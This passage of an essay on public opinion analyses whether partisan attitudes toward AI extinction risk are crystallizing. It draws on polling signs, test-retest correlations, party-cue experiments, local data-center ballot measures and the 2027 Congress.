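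Data centers themselves look more like GM food than like climate change. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. Opposition had risen by similar amounts among Democrats and Republicans over the previous months. People who object to a building near their homes have a reason that doesn't depend on party, and a ballot measure carries no party label. If concern about extinction became part of that local anger, it might grow stronger without dividing the parties any further. Slogans like the one in South Carolina push toward a party divide.

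### Signs that views have crystallized

Pollsters could measure signs that attitudes to AI extinction risk were crystallizing. Four signs are especially useful, and researchers have seen only one of them, in an early form.

| Sign | State of the evidence on AI extinction |
|---|---|
| The party gap is widest among the best informed | No published figures |
| Test-retest correlations rise | One reading on AI in general, none on extinction |
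| Party cues have less effect in experiments | No experiment yet, so no starting point |
| Views line up with positions on other issues | Partly observed since 2023 |

The gap between parties should widen with political awareness if Zaller's polarization pattern has set in. Pollsters can already check this by sorting people with a few factual questions about politics, but they need a large sample. A poll of 2,000 partisans, a quarter of them classed as well informed, would usually detect the pattern only if the party gap were about 15 points wider among the well informed than among everyone else. The pattern is strong and long-standing on climate change. Finding it on AI extinction would be good evidence that leaders' messages had caused the party gap. An equal gap at every level of awareness would instead suggest a cause that people can feel without following politics, such as distrust of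 the president.

The Annenberg panel provides one measurement of test-retest correlation, 0.64 over four months for views of AI's impact on the country, but showing a rise takes at least two. A higher correlation over the same interval in 2027 would mean that people's views had settled. Both measurements have to use the same question, since better wording would raise the correlation by reducing error, even if opinions were no firmer.

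Cue effects should shrink as people collect more considerations, as Zaller's formula predicts. But an effect could also be weak because most participants already know that Trump calls the danger a hoax, in which case telling them again will change little, however loosely they hold their views. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could show Republicans a warning from Hawley instead. People who had merely heard the party line would have a new reason to reconsider, while people whose views had crystallized would mostly ignore him. Nobody has run even the basic version of this experiment on extinction, and the best time for a baseline was before September 2026.

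The one sign that has begun to appear is a closer tie to other issues. In 2023, ideology barely predicted concern about AI extinction, with conservatives three points more concerned than liberals. By September 2026, liberals were 17 points more concerned. That is a 20-point swing in about three and a half years, or nearly six points a year, about twice as fast as the gap on global warming grew between 1997 and 2008. The comparison somewhat overstates AI's relative speed, because liberals and conservatives usually differ more than Democrats and Republicans do. Ideology is also still a weak predictor of concern about AI. Guessing that every liberal was worried and every conservative wasn't would be right about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The same guess about Democrats and Republicans on global warming in 2021 would have been right about 77% of the time.

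Congress may supply the next big cue. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and Hashim thinks strong AI legislation has become much more likely. If 95% of one party and 10% of the other backed an AI safety law, as in the invented vote in Cohen's experiment, voters who heard about it would learn which side their party was on. If the parties split less clearly, as they did on food labels in 2016, voters would have to make up their own minds.
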